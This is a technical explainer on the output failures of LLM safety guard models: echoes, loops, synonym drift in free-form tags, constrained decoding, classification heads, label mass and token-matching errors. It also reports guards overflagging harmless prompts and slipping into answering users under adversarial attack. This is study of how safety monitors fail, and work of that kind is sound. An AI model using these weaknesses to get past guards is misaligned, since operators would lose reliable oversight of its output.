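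Two heads were active in both conditions. In the spontaneous loops, their activity peaked only at the second repetition, when the text already contained two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin some other way and then trigger the copying mechanism. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the second prompt both adds a copy and omits the ordinary sentence. The model is also small and has no instruction training.

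An echo would be copied repetition, since its words come from the prompt. In the experiment, however, one occurrence of a phrase wasn't enough to make the model copy it, and the judged text usually appears only once in a guard's prompt. The risk should be higher when the reply restates the user's question, and highest when the reply is stuck in a loop, because the prompt then contains many copies of the same phrase. The guard might continue the loop it is supposed to assess. This too is an inference, but developers could easily test it by giving a guard looping replies.

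### When a copy is the most probable answer

Induction heads work one token at a time, but a copy can also be the most probable output as a whole. In the doctoral thesis *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2023) searched for the most probable complete output of three 7-billion-parameter models. An exhaustive search is possible because adding a token can never raise the probability of a text. For example, once the program has found a complete answer with a probability of 1 in 5,000, it can discard every unfinished answer that is already less probable.

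Yoshida ran the search on 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA, which had no instruction training, the most probable answer was empty in 70.7% of cases. In a random sample of ten of its non-empty answers, four repeated all or part of the prompt. Among models with instruction training, two of ten answers from Guanaco consisted only of a phrase from the prompt, and none of the ten from Alpaca copied it. These samples are too small to estimate how often each model copies the prompt.

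A copy can win even when it is improbable, because the good answers split the remaining probability among themselves. Suppose a model copies its input with probability c, and N equally good answers share the rest. Each good answer then has a probability of (1 − c)/N, and the copy is the most probable single output if

c > (1 − c)/N, or equivalently N > (1 − c)/c

If c is 1%, the copy becomes the most likely output once there are 100 good answers. Yoshida makes this argument about translation, where some training examples contain an untranslated copy instead of a translation.

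The formula implies that a guard is less likely to copy the text it is judging when it chooses from a short list of labels. With two equally probable labels, a copy needs a probability above one third to be more likely than either label. If the guard can explain its judgment in any of 10,000 equally probable wordings, a copy needs only about 0.01% to be more likely than any one of them.

Guards don't normally search for the most probable complete output, though. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. Thousands of good explanations might begin with "The reply", and together they make "The" far more probable than the first word of a copy. Yoshida cites a translation experiment by Ott and colleagues (2018) in which copies made up 10% of the training data. Accuracy fell by more than half with every decoding method except greedy search. So a greedy guard isn't likely to echo just because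 an explanation can be worded in many ways.

The prompt's layout probably matters more. The judged text is often the longest part of a guard's prompt and comes close to the end. Llama Guard's template follows it with an instruction to give a verdict, which makes "safe" or "unsafe" the natural continuation. If a prompt ended with the conversation, the guard might write another line of it instead.

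### Echoes, quotations and answers

An echo is easy to confuse with two other kinds of output. In the invented examples below, a guard is judging the earlier exchange about cough syrup.

| Kind | Output |
|---|---|
| Echo | After a meal. |
| Quotation | The reply says "After a meal", which is advice on taking a medicine. Verdict: unsafe |
| Assistant's answer | Either is fine, but check the label on the bottle. |

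When a guard quotes the text it is judging, a person can check the guard's reason against that text. Quoting probably relies on the same copying circuits as echoing, but the guard adds an assessment. A developer who blocked all copying would lose these useful quotations as well as the echoes. Yoshida similarly objects to blocking repeated phrases in chatbots, because a user who asks for proofreading wants most of the text back.

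In the third case, the guard responds to the user as a chat assistant would. Its answer contains information that isn't in the prompt, so copying can't explain it. The likely cause is the base model's earlier training, since many of the general language models that developers fine-tune into guards have already learned to answer requests. A user's message still looks like a request inside a guard's prompt, so the guard may answer it if its own training hasn't fully replaced the older behaviour. This should happen more often when the guard checks a user's message than when it checks a reply, because the message hasn't been answered yet.

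*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls this failure "helpful mode" and reports it in 13.6% of outputs from the guard Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of outputs from the guard Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The test prompts included deliberate attacks, so these rates may not apply to ordinary use.

Published examples of a guard or judge model echoing the judged text instead of giving a verdict are hard to find, and there seems to be no measured rate. Echoes may be rare, but many evaluations would also miss them. A test that records only whether the software found a valid verdict counts an echo, a loop and an assistant-style answer as the same failure. Evaluators could find likely echoes by checking outputs without a verdict for long passages that also appear in the judged text.

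## Why do free-form tags drift into synonyms and word salad?

A free-form tag usually has several acceptable wordings, and a language model divides its probability among them. A guard model may therefore describe the same risk differently from one message to the next, or choose a vague tag because no single precise wording is probable enough. Researchers have documented inconsistent wording in many tagging systems, but there is much less evidence of word salad, and hardly any from guard models.

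### How a vague tag can win

Suppose a guard judges an email that sends the reader to a fake bank website and asks for a password. The guard has no list of tags to choose from and gives its possible answers these invented probabilities:

| Tag | Probability |
|---|---|
| harmful content | 0.20 |
| phishing | 0.14 |
| credential theft | 0.13 |
| fake login page | 0.12 |
| email scam | 0.11 |
| password fraud | 0.10 |
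| all other tags together | 0.20 |

The five specific tags express the same idea and have a combined probability of 0.60. But "harmful content" is the most probable single tag, so greedy decoding picks it, and the moderator gets a tag that is accurate but almost uninformative.

Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so synonyms mainly cause problems when they begin with different words, as every tag in this example does. If the three most probable specific tags had been "phishing", "phishing email" and "phishing attempt", their combined probability would have given "phishing" 0.39 as the first word, and the guard would have chosen it over "harmful".

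With sampling, the model can produce the specific tags, but a low temperature makes them much less likely. The table below leaves out the rare tags and assumes that the first word determines the rest of the tag.

| Decoding | One of the five specific tags | "harmful content" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65% | 35% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 41% | 59% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

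Sampling makes tags inconsistent. If the guard classifies the email twice at temperature 1 and writes a specific tag both times, the two tags will be identical only about 20% of the time. A program that counts phishing reports by tag would split them into five groups.

### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. A surface form is one string of words for an idea. In the paper's main example, a multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't among the options. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" can score higher. GPT-3 also correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written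 as "U.S. of A."

The effect matters most when software has to pick or compare individual strings. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a model that writes freely will probably give a valid answer as long as most of its probability goes to valid strings. They also suggest that competition may explain why uncertain models write overly generic text, as in the phishing example, but they left this idea for future work.

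To test their account, they reversed questions about cause and effect. In the original form, GPT-3 gave a higher probability to "it was crowded" than to "it was 3 AM" as the ending of "The bar closed because". In the reversed form, each explanation comes first, and they measured the probability that "the bar closed" follows. Synonyms can't compete because only one string is scored, and GPT-3 chose the right answer, "it was 3 AM". Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability of that ending from about −16 to −20 in the original form, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed form stayed at about −12.

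Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason choosing the most probable option works poorly. Their overall results are less clear than this example. Reversing the questions raised accuracy in four of eight models, made no difference in one and lowered it in three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

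Their remedy is to divide the probability of an answer by its usual probability in the same kind of task:

score = P(answer | this question) / P(answer | the task in general)

This penalizes answers that would be likely for any message. Suppose "harmful content" has a probability of 0.10 for an average message and "phishing" has 0.01. For the email above, "harmful content" scores 0.20/0.10 = 2 and "phishing" scores 0.14/0.01 = 14. However, the method needs a set of candidates to score, so a guard that makes up its own tags would first have to generate several.

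A simpler remedy is to show the model the permitted answers. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured label mass, the total probability of the permitted answers. Competition can't change the model's choice if

1 − label mass < P(top answer) − P(second answer)

because even if all the missing probability belonged to synonyms of the second answer, it couldn't catch up. Suppose the permitted tags are "phishing" and "harmful content". With the probabilities in the first table, label mass is only 0.34 and the gap is 0.06, so synonyms could decide the result. If listing the tags in the prompt raised "phishing" to 0.60 and "harmful content" to 0.30, the missing 0.10 would be smaller than the gap of 0.30, and synonyms could no longer matter.

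In tests on three question sets, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt listed the answers and included two worked examples, competition between synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-trained models. But this didn't always improve accuracy. Two older models without instruction training did best when the prompt contained only the question, even though they then gave the permitted answers the least total probability. Listing the answers helps a model use permitted words, but doesn't ensure that it chooses the right one.

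Competition also makes free-form tags sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a model that assigns a probability of 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", two phrases for the same clinical judgment. When the prompt presents the same information in different words, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The top phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60. Similarly, editing a guard's instructions could change its tags without changing its judgments.

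### How words from different tags get mixed

Besides synonyms, sampling can produce nonsense if the model starts one tag and continues with another. Suppose a guard could describe the phishing email as "fake login page", "urgent payment request" or "stolen brand identity". After each word, it has a 95% chance of staying with the same tag and a 2.5% chance of switching to each of the others. The probability that it finishes the tag it started is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The other 10% of its outputs are mixtures. Some make sense, such as "fake payment request", while others, such as "urgent brand page", are meaningless.

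| Temperature | Share of mixed tags |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 43% |

Longer tags go wrong more often because the model can switch from one possible tag to another after every word. Lowering the temperature prevents most of these mixtures but makes vague tags and loops more likely, so no single temperature avoids all of these problems.

A model can produce nonsense tags even without random sampling. In *Open Vocabulary Extreme Classification Using Generative Models*, Simig, Petroni and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Meta to write category tags for Amazon products, including categories absent from its training data. It tagged a nail gun with a nickel-cadmium battery "ni-cad nails", and a nest box for birds called purple martins "martini boxes". Their decoding methods always followed the most probable outputs, without random draws, so the model itself must have given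 these combinations relatively high probability.

The same ability to combine words also produced good tags. Of the correct new tags, 89% were phrases from the product description, copied exactly or made plural. The other 11%, such as "Wine Glasses" and "Patio Furniture Sets", combined information from different parts of the description.

### What happens when models tag millions of texts

Researchers at Alibaba used ChatGPT to tag the requests in chatbot training datasets and let it make up its own tags. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that it produced more than 100,000 different tags, including "information request", "request for information", "request for more information" and "additional information request".

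The researchers first deleted every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then removed differences in capitalization, punctuation and word endings, which left 7,157. Next, they used a model to turn each tag into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They merged tags whose embeddings were close together, which left 6,587. Finally, they combined tags that almost always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

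Cleaning reduced ChatGPT's 100,000 tags to some 6,600, mostly by deleting rare tags, so the reduction doesn't show that most of them were synonyms. The first step deleted more than 90% of the tags for being rare, without checking what they meant. The two merging steps after that removed only 23% of the remainder. Some of the cleaned tags still had several meanings. GPT-4 checked a sample and judged that 86.6% kept the same meaning across different requests.

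*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows how the cleaning works today, on a much larger scale. The team wanted a library of concepts for training a language model whose decisions people could trace. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote tags for each one.

| Step | What remained |
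|---|---|
| Collect the tags | about 500 million tags |
| Remove exact duplicates | 14 million different tags |
| Standardize the format, compute embeddings and group similar tags | 80,000 groups |
| Discard groups whose tags don't belong together | about 63,000 groups |
| Name each group and merge groups with nearly the same meaning | 33,732 concepts |

In the third step, "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" should end up in the same group. In the fourth, a language model scored how well the tags in each group fitted together, separately checking tags near the centre, tags near the edge and a random selection. In the last step, a language model read 50 to 100 tags from each group and gave the group a name. The researchers then linked groups whose names and descriptions had very similar embeddings, and the model wrote one new name for each linked set. They repeated this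 with looser thresholds until few groups were left to merge.

Madsen and colleagues also tried Microsoft's Phi models as taggers. The models followed the required format but fell into repetition loops, so the team rejected them for long tagging jobs. This is direct evidence that models can loop while writing free-form tags, although the Mistral model did not loop on the same kind of task.

Newer models still produce synonyms. *LabelMate* (2026) describes a system for labelling problem reports in software projects. Without a list to choose from, language models produced many variations of the same labels. The researchers grouped these variations and picked a representative label for each group. They kept 275 of the representative labels and rejected 254 as not descriptive enough, so nearly half were too vague even after the synonyms had been merged.

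A model is more likely to produce synonyms when it can't see which tags it has already used. *RAILS* (2026) presents a system that sorts documents into topics in parallel batches, and notes that two batches can produce different names for the same new topic. The system therefore shows the model similar existing labels, and runs only a few batches at first so that common topics have names before many batches run at once. It also merges a new label into an existing one if their embeddings are close enough. A guard that judges each message separately has the same problem, because its prompt doesn't include the tags it gave earlier messages, such as "credential theft" for an email it judged yesterday.

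Merging similar tags is risky for a guard model because tags that are close in meaning can call for different decisions. An automatic merge might treat "phishing" and "phishing awareness training" as the same topic, which would do little harm in a library of concepts but could make a filter block safety advice.

### Training and scoring open tags

The usual training method also penalizes synonyms. If a training example is tagged "phishing" and the model gives a high probability to "credential theft", training lowers that probability, even though the tag is correct. The same thing happens when an example has several correct tags, because the model writes them in sequence and only one can come first.

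Simig and colleagues changed the training loss so that any correct tag not yet written counts as a right answer. Suppose three correct tags each have a probability of 0.3 of coming first. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, which is a large penalty. The revised loss adds the three probabilities, giving −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. On a collection of European Union legal documents, this change raised a precision score for the model's first tag from 50.2% to 52.6%. The revised loss credits only tags listed in the training data, so an unlisted synonym still counts as a mistake.

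Differences in wording also cause problems in scoring. Exact matching rejects "Kids' books" if the reference answer is "Childrens' books". For the top new tag on each Amazon product, Simig and colleagues measured a precision of 8.3% with exact matching, 9.8% when they allowed small spelling differences, and 10.2% when they accepted tags with a very similar meaning.

Even the last figure is too low, because the reference answers were incomplete. The researchers reviewed 142 new tags by hand and found that 65% were sensible. Of the 116 tags that didn't match any reference answer in meaning, 59% were sensible. One example was "eyebrow pencils" for an eyebrow pencil, which the reference answers had left out.

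Many researchers therefore ask another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses this method because a forecast of "the FBI" should match "Federal Bureau of Investigation". *ProGuard* (2025) instead uses prepared lists of synonyms to score a guard that can name risks outside its taxonomy.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, use a judge for a guard that checks the actions of robots. The guard sees a photograph and a proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. It decides whether the action is risky, chooses one of seven risk types and describes the hazard in its own words. Software can check the risk type directly, but GPT-4o has to judge the description. Its judgments agreed closely with those of people, with a kappa of 0.90. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect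 and 0 is what chance would produce.)

The general models that Choi and colleagues tested usually scored higher when choosing one of seven risk types than when describing the hazard in their own words. Free wording explains only part of this gap, because finding the exact hazard is also harder than choosing a category. Qwen-3-VL-4B got 10.5% of hazards right on real photographs and 48.6% on computer-generated images, while its score on risk types changed little, from 51.0% to 53.5%. The answer format was the same in both tests, so it can't explain why the hazard score was so much lower on photographs.

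Judges are less reliable when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), a study of labels for objects in images, judges had to decide whether a new label was a synonym of the reference label, a more specific term, or the name of a different object. The main judge's kappa with human labels was 0.51, below the study's minimum of 0.6. When the first two options were combined into "same object", the judges' kappas were between 0.65 and 0.80. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and its smaller version both accepted too many verbs as correct descriptions of images, and their judgments differed noticeably.

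A judge can probably recognize "credential theft" as a reasonable guard tag for a phishing email. It may be less reliable at deciding whether the tag means the same as "phishing", is narrower, or names a separate risk. An operator who wants to apply different rules to these risks needs to know which is true.

### Is there evidence of word salad in guards?

The clearest published examples of broken guard output come from guards with fixed labels. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows two cases in which a guard gave a verdict and then continued with an unrelated headline about Indian politics. Aegis Guard, which is based on Llama Guard, did this when judging a conversation about body odour, and Llama Guard did it when judging a question about spelling mistakes in dictionaries. In a third case, Llama Guard 2 answered "unsafe" with the code S6 and then repeated "://safe" many times.

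The headlines are ordinary English in the wrong place and the third case is a repetition loop, so none of these outputs is word salad. But they show that a guard trained to give short labels can keep generating text after its verdict. A program that read only the first word would still have found a valid verdict in all three cases.

The published evidence has no clear examples of word salad from a guard model that writes its own tags, and nobody seems to have measured how often it occurs. The Amazon study comes closest, where 35% of the reviewed new tags were not sensible. But that figure includes meaningful phrases that didn't fit the product, such as "mono microphones", and the model was older and had no safety task.

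Cleaning can also hide word salad. A meaningless phrase is unlikely to recur many times in the same words, so a filter like the one in *#InsTag* would delete it before anyone saw it. Madsen and colleagues checked their tags before cleaning. A language model rated the relevance of 21.3 million tag-passage pairs from 1 to 5, where 2 meant minimally relevant, and 97.5% scored at least 2. Most word salad should be in the remaining 2.5%, along with meaningful tags that were wrong, although the model might give a 2 to a senseless phrase that contains one relevant word. The team had also chosen its tagger for reliability, so a guard built on a less stable model could do worse.

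## How does a fixed set of labels change what the model can write?

A fixed label set doesn't by itself stop a guard from writing other things. In the *ThinkGuard* examples, two guards that should have written only labels continued with a headline about Indian politics. How much the labels restrict a guard depends on how the developer enforces them. Training the model to write only labels makes invalid output rare. Constrained decoding, which blocks all other tokens, can make it impossible, as can an architecture that can't generate text. But a guard that has to return a label will return one even when the underlying model would otherwise have written something else.

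### Three ways to close the output

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. To write a verdict reliably, such a model has to move its probability from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens onto two words. Fine-tuning on 29,095 prompts was enough to achieve this. Fewer than 0.07% of verdicts matched neither label, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

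Fine-tuning lowers the probability of other tokens, but not to zero, so loops, echoes and invented labels remain possible. The model can also give a valid verdict and then keep writing too long. When Alderete and colleagues trained models to add a one-sentence reason after the verdict, they excluded one of ten random seeds because more than 1% of its outputs reached the length limit.

At each step of generation, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and then applies the usual decoding rule. If a guard can write only "safe" or "unsafe" and must then stop, it can't loop, copy a sentence, produce word salad or make up a label. This guarantee requires a finite list of answers, because a rule that allowed any number of category codes would permit "S1,S1,S1" until the output reached its length limit. The model's copying circuits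 still work under the constraint, so a message full of the word "safe" might make that label more likely.

A classification head removes the writing altogether. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard whose first version wrote its label as text. In the new version, the model's internal state after each token is a list h of 1,024 numbers, which goes to a head with two outputs:

P(unsafe) = the "unsafe" component of softmax(Wh + b)

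Here W contains 1,024 weights for each of the two classes, b adds a constant to each, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The developers removed the layer that scores words, so this guard can't write anything. They did this for speed, because the guard checks a reply after every token and writing out a label each time would multiply the computation.

*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Meta's Llama Guard small enough to run on a phone. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, but a verdict needs only 20 of them: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, "S", a comma, a line break and the end-of-turn token. Meta kept only these 20 in the output layer, which reduced the layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000. The guard still writes one token at a time. It can't write any words except "safe" and "unsafe", but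 its architecture doesn't prevent it from writing "safe,safe,safe" or a category number without the "S".

| Method | Label outside the list | Loop | Echo or word salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | rare | rare | rare |
| Constrained decoding with a finite list | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Output layer with 20 tokens, after training | rare | rare | impossible in ordinary words |
| Classification head | impossible | impossible | impossible |

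All four can still give the wrong label. Alderete and colleagues also tested two models without any safety training, using software to choose whichever of the two label words had the higher score. This gave a valid label every time, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts, was 51.5% for one model and 48.0% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

After training, a head and a written verdict did about equally well. Balanced accuracy was 78.0% or 80.8% with a head and 78.7% or 81.3% with a written verdict, depending on the fine-tuning method. The study was so small that these differences could be due to chance. Both formats also made the models overcautious. Models with a head wrongly flagged 53% to 62% of harmless prompts that look harmful, and those with a written verdict flagged 46% to 66%. A head therefore removed the risk of malformed output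 without measurably reducing accuracy, at least for small models trained on one dataset.

### What label mass reveals

If a model still has its full vocabulary, software can read a verdict without letting it write anything. It takes the probabilities of the two labels as the next token and ignores the rest:

P(unsafe) = p(unsafe) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)]

This is the probability that constrained sampling would pick "unsafe" at temperature 1. In terms of the scores z from which the model computes its probabilities, it equals

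P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(z(safe) − z(unsafe)))

so the result depends only on the gap between two scores. The scores of all other tokens cancel out, and with them any information about what the model would have written if left alone. Label mass, here p(safe) + p(unsafe), restores that information.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p(unsafe) | 0.55 | 0.011 |
| p(safe) | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| P(unsafe) after blocking | 0.79 | 0.79 |
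| Label mass | 0.70 | 0.014 |

In the first case, "unsafe" is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so the model would have written it under greedy decoding anyway. In the second, 98.6% of the probability belongs to other tokens, so the model was about to write something else. The 79% comes from comparing two unlikely continuations. If the most probable token was "Answer", for example, the model might have gone on to write "Answer: safe", the opposite of the verdict the software reports.

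The formula is still useful when label mass is high, because it gives a graded score that an operator can compare with a threshold. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested how well different confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones when general models do ordinary classification tasks. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Scores based on token probabilities averaged 0.74 to 0.77. Asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling ten answers and counting how often they agreed, gave 0.57 to 0.66.

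Label mass can vary between inputs as well as between models. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) examined models that judge videos by answering A or B. At the position the software checked first, the two labels had less than 1% of the probability in every test of one model, GLM. For another model, InternVL, they had at least 99.99% on ordinary videos but between 5% and 33% on a different set of inputs, so a check on ordinary videos alone would have missed the problem. A developer should measure label mass on the kinds of message that the guard will judge.

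A classification head doesn't allow this check, because the probabilities of its two classes add up to 1 for any input. An unreadable message therefore produces the same kind of output as a clear one.

### Reading the verdict in the right place

When label mass is low, the model often gives its verdict a few tokens later. Inan and colleagues designed the first Llama Guard to give its decision in the first token, but version 3 writes two line breaks before "safe" or "unsafe". In one test in *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the guard blocked almost everything it should have, but it appeared to block nothing because the software compared the labels at the very first position. Both labels had almost no probability there, and "safe" always had more than "unsafe".

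Zhang and colleagues corrected this by adding the line breaks to the prompt and reading the next position. For WildGuard, they added the words "Harmful request:", which the model writes before its first answer. They also recorded the average label mass in every run. If it was well below 1, they treated the run as a formatting failure and didn't interpret the block rate.

Such an error is dangerous because the output looks normal. If an unconstrained guard wrote two line breaks and was then cut off, its output would visibly fail to parse. The formula turns the same mistake into a valid label with a plausible score, and on a dashboard the guard would appear to have found no unsafe messages.

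### How often trained models leave the list

A trained model can write an out-of-vocabulary label, one outside the fixed set, unless its output is constrained. Kasliwal and Singh (2026), in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, counted these labels in an eBay system that assigns topics to messages between buyers and sellers. They fine-tuned three language models to choose from 112 topics and tested them on 39,172 examples.

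| Model size | Examples with an out-of-vocabulary label | Share | Different new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 42 | 0.11% | 22 |
| 4 billion | 54 | 0.14% | 17 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 0.26% | 29 |

The largest model produced labels outside the list most often. Most of these were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue", which combine familiar parts of the taxonomy in a new way. The tagger for Amazon products did the same when it produced "martini boxes". The eBay models' new labels were usually sensible topics that were not on the list.

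In production, software replaces common new labels with the closest existing topic and discards the rest. A guard would need a stricter rule, because discarding an unknown label that appears in place of the verdict leaves no decision. If the guard writes "unsafe" and then an unknown category, the software can drop the category and still block the message.

Kasliwal and Singh compared these models with DeBERTa-V3, which has 186 million parameters and a separate output for each topic, so it can't make up a new topic. With 10 topics, DeBERTa had a macro-F1 score (which gives rare and common topics equal weight) of 0.54, and the 8-billion-parameter model had 0.47. The larger model scored higher than DeBERTa on the longer lists, with 0.56 against 0.51 for 25 topics and 0.47 against 0.35 for all 112. The output format may not be the cause of these differences, because the larger model has more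 than 40 times as many parameters. Llama Guard's 14 categories fall between the two shorter lists, where either design could score higher.

### Does blocking other tokens improve the answers?

Constrained decoding turns every invalid answer into a valid one, which should help if the model would otherwise have written the right label in an invalid form. It can also do harm, because the model might have written the right label after an introduction that the constraint forbids. Cook and Song measured both effects in eleven general models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and five classification tasks, without training the models on those tasks.

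The model had to begin its answer with a label when it was constrained, and software searched the answer for a label when it was not. The table gives the percentage of items that changed from wrong or unreadable to right, followed by the percentage that changed from right to wrong. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories, CLINC150 has 151 kinds of request to an assistant, and the task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence supports a claim.

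| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 4 E2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | +1.66 / −11.59 | +0.16 / −0.03 | +0.55 / −0.39 | 0 / 0 |
| CLINC150 | +3.00 / −6.07 | +0.31 / −2.78 | +2.56 / −1.82 | +0.04 / 0 |
| FEVER | +1.13 / −0.19 | 0 / −0.10 | +0.59 / −0.15 | +0.01 / −0.01 |

On Banking77, the constraint lowered the smallest Llama model's score by almost ten percentage points. Cook and Song attribute such losses to low label mass. Without the constraint, the models sometimes began with a bullet point, the word "Answer:" or formatting marks. The constraint blocked these openings, so the model had to choose among tokens that all had very low probabilities, as in the second case above. The first token then determined which labels the model could still write.

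Asking for the label in JSON, a structured data format, made the effect larger. On FEVER, the smallest Llama model went from wrong to right on 32.25% of the items and from right to wrong on 35.92%. The constraint therefore changed whether the answer was right for more than two thirds of the items. Overall accuracy fell by less than four points, so an evaluation that compared only total scores would have missed most of these changes.

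Constraining the output hardly changed larger models, because they had few errors to fix. In the Gemma 4 family, the error rate across the unconstrained formats was 0.22% for the smallest model and 0.01% for the 31-billion-parameter model. Excluding the two Llama models, average accuracy was 72.4% without constraints and 72.3% with them.

Alderete and colleagues compared the two methods on prompt safety, using Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general model, without any safety training. When the model wrote its verdict freely, balanced accuracy was 76.8% on their main test and 80.2% on ToxicChat. When software compared the scores of the two label words instead, balanced accuracy rose to 78.9% and 84.0%. These are single runs, and the figures don't show whether the gain came from replacing unusable verdicts or changing usable ones. They suggest that losses like those on Banking77 aren't inevitable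 when a list has only two labels and those labels differ from the first token.

Longer labels cause a further difficulty, because several may begin with the same token. In a sentiment task that Cook and Song used, "very positive" and "very negative" both start with "very". Suppose a model gives its five labels these invented probabilities:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| positive | 0.36 |
| very positive | 0.24 |
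| very negative | 0.20 |
| neutral | 0.12 |
| negative | 0.08 |

The most probable label is "positive", but the first token "very" has a combined probability of 0.44, so greedy decoding picks it and then has to finish with "very positive". Software can avoid this by calculating the probability of every complete label before choosing one. In practice the difference rarely mattered, since both methods had an average accuracy of 72.3%.

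### Which token stands for the label

Two labels that look identical on a screen can be different tokens. Many vocabularies have one token for "safe" and another for "safe" with a space in front, because words in running text usually follow a space. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities:

| | Without a space | With a space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| unsafe | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

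Software that compares only the tokens without a leading space calculates P(unsafe) = 0.15/0.25 = 0.60 and blocks the message. Adding the probabilities of the two versions of each label gives P(unsafe) = 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22, and the message passes. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* sums the two versions to calculate label mass. Zhang and colleagues used the tokens with a leading space because their guards wrote those.

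Matching tokens too loosely can count unintended words as answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that a rule accepting any token that starts with "no", ignoring capitalization and leading spaces, matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including " not" and " November". The loose matching changed AUROC by at most about 0.001, presumably because the model gave the unintended tokens little probability when it had to answer.

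The choice of label can matter much more when a general model has to answer under constraints. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) tested eight models on four tasks, including ToxicChat. They asked for the same judgments as whole numbers, decimals between 0 and 1, percentages, true-or-false answers or degrees of agreement. Decimals agreed best with human labels. For the smaller models, the average rank correlation was 0.51 with decimals, 0.27 with true-or-false answers and 0.20 with whole numbers. Digits usually worked better than number words, and a space or line break before the answer helped every model family except Phi.

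These results don't show that guards should answer with decimals. Two of the four tasks had graded human ratings, which a true-or-false answer can't match closely, and the models hadn't been trained on any of the formats. A guard trained to write "safe" and "unsafe" would probably do worse with a format it had never seen. The effect can also be arbitrary. When Hamilton and Mimno asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, its rating changed depending on whether the permitted digits included a leading space.

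Single letters are a popular alternative to full labels because each letter takes only one token. In Cook and Song's tests, replacing full labels with letters lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points on average. The model has to link each letter to its meaning, whereas the words in a label such as "refund_not_showing_up" already give the meaning.

Category codes fall somewhere in between. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) notes that Llama Guard writes "S1" as two tokens, "S" and "1", and distinguishes several probabilities that a program could report for S1. For example, the guard might have a 20% chance of answering "unsafe" and, if it does, a 90% chance of naming S1 first. If it named another category first, it would add S1 half the time.

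| Probability | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S1 comes first, given that the verdict is "unsafe" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The guard answers "unsafe" and names S1 first | 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The guard answers "unsafe" and names S1 anywhere | 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.19 |

A program that read only the probability of the token "1" would report 90% confidence that a message involves a violent crime, even though the guard will most likely label that message safe.

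Developers can also add new tokens to the vocabulary just for verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter guard from GeneralAnalysis has two special tokens for each of seven categories, one for text that violates the policy and one for text that doesn't. This avoids confusion over spaces and synonyms. But common software treats special tokens as markup and removes them when it converts output into text. GeneralAnalysis warns users to switch this off so that the verdict isn't deleted.

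### GLiGuard: labels as part of the input

A classification head normally has a fixed number of outputs, so an operator who wants different categories needs a new head. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the labels into the input. The guard is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, which reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any.

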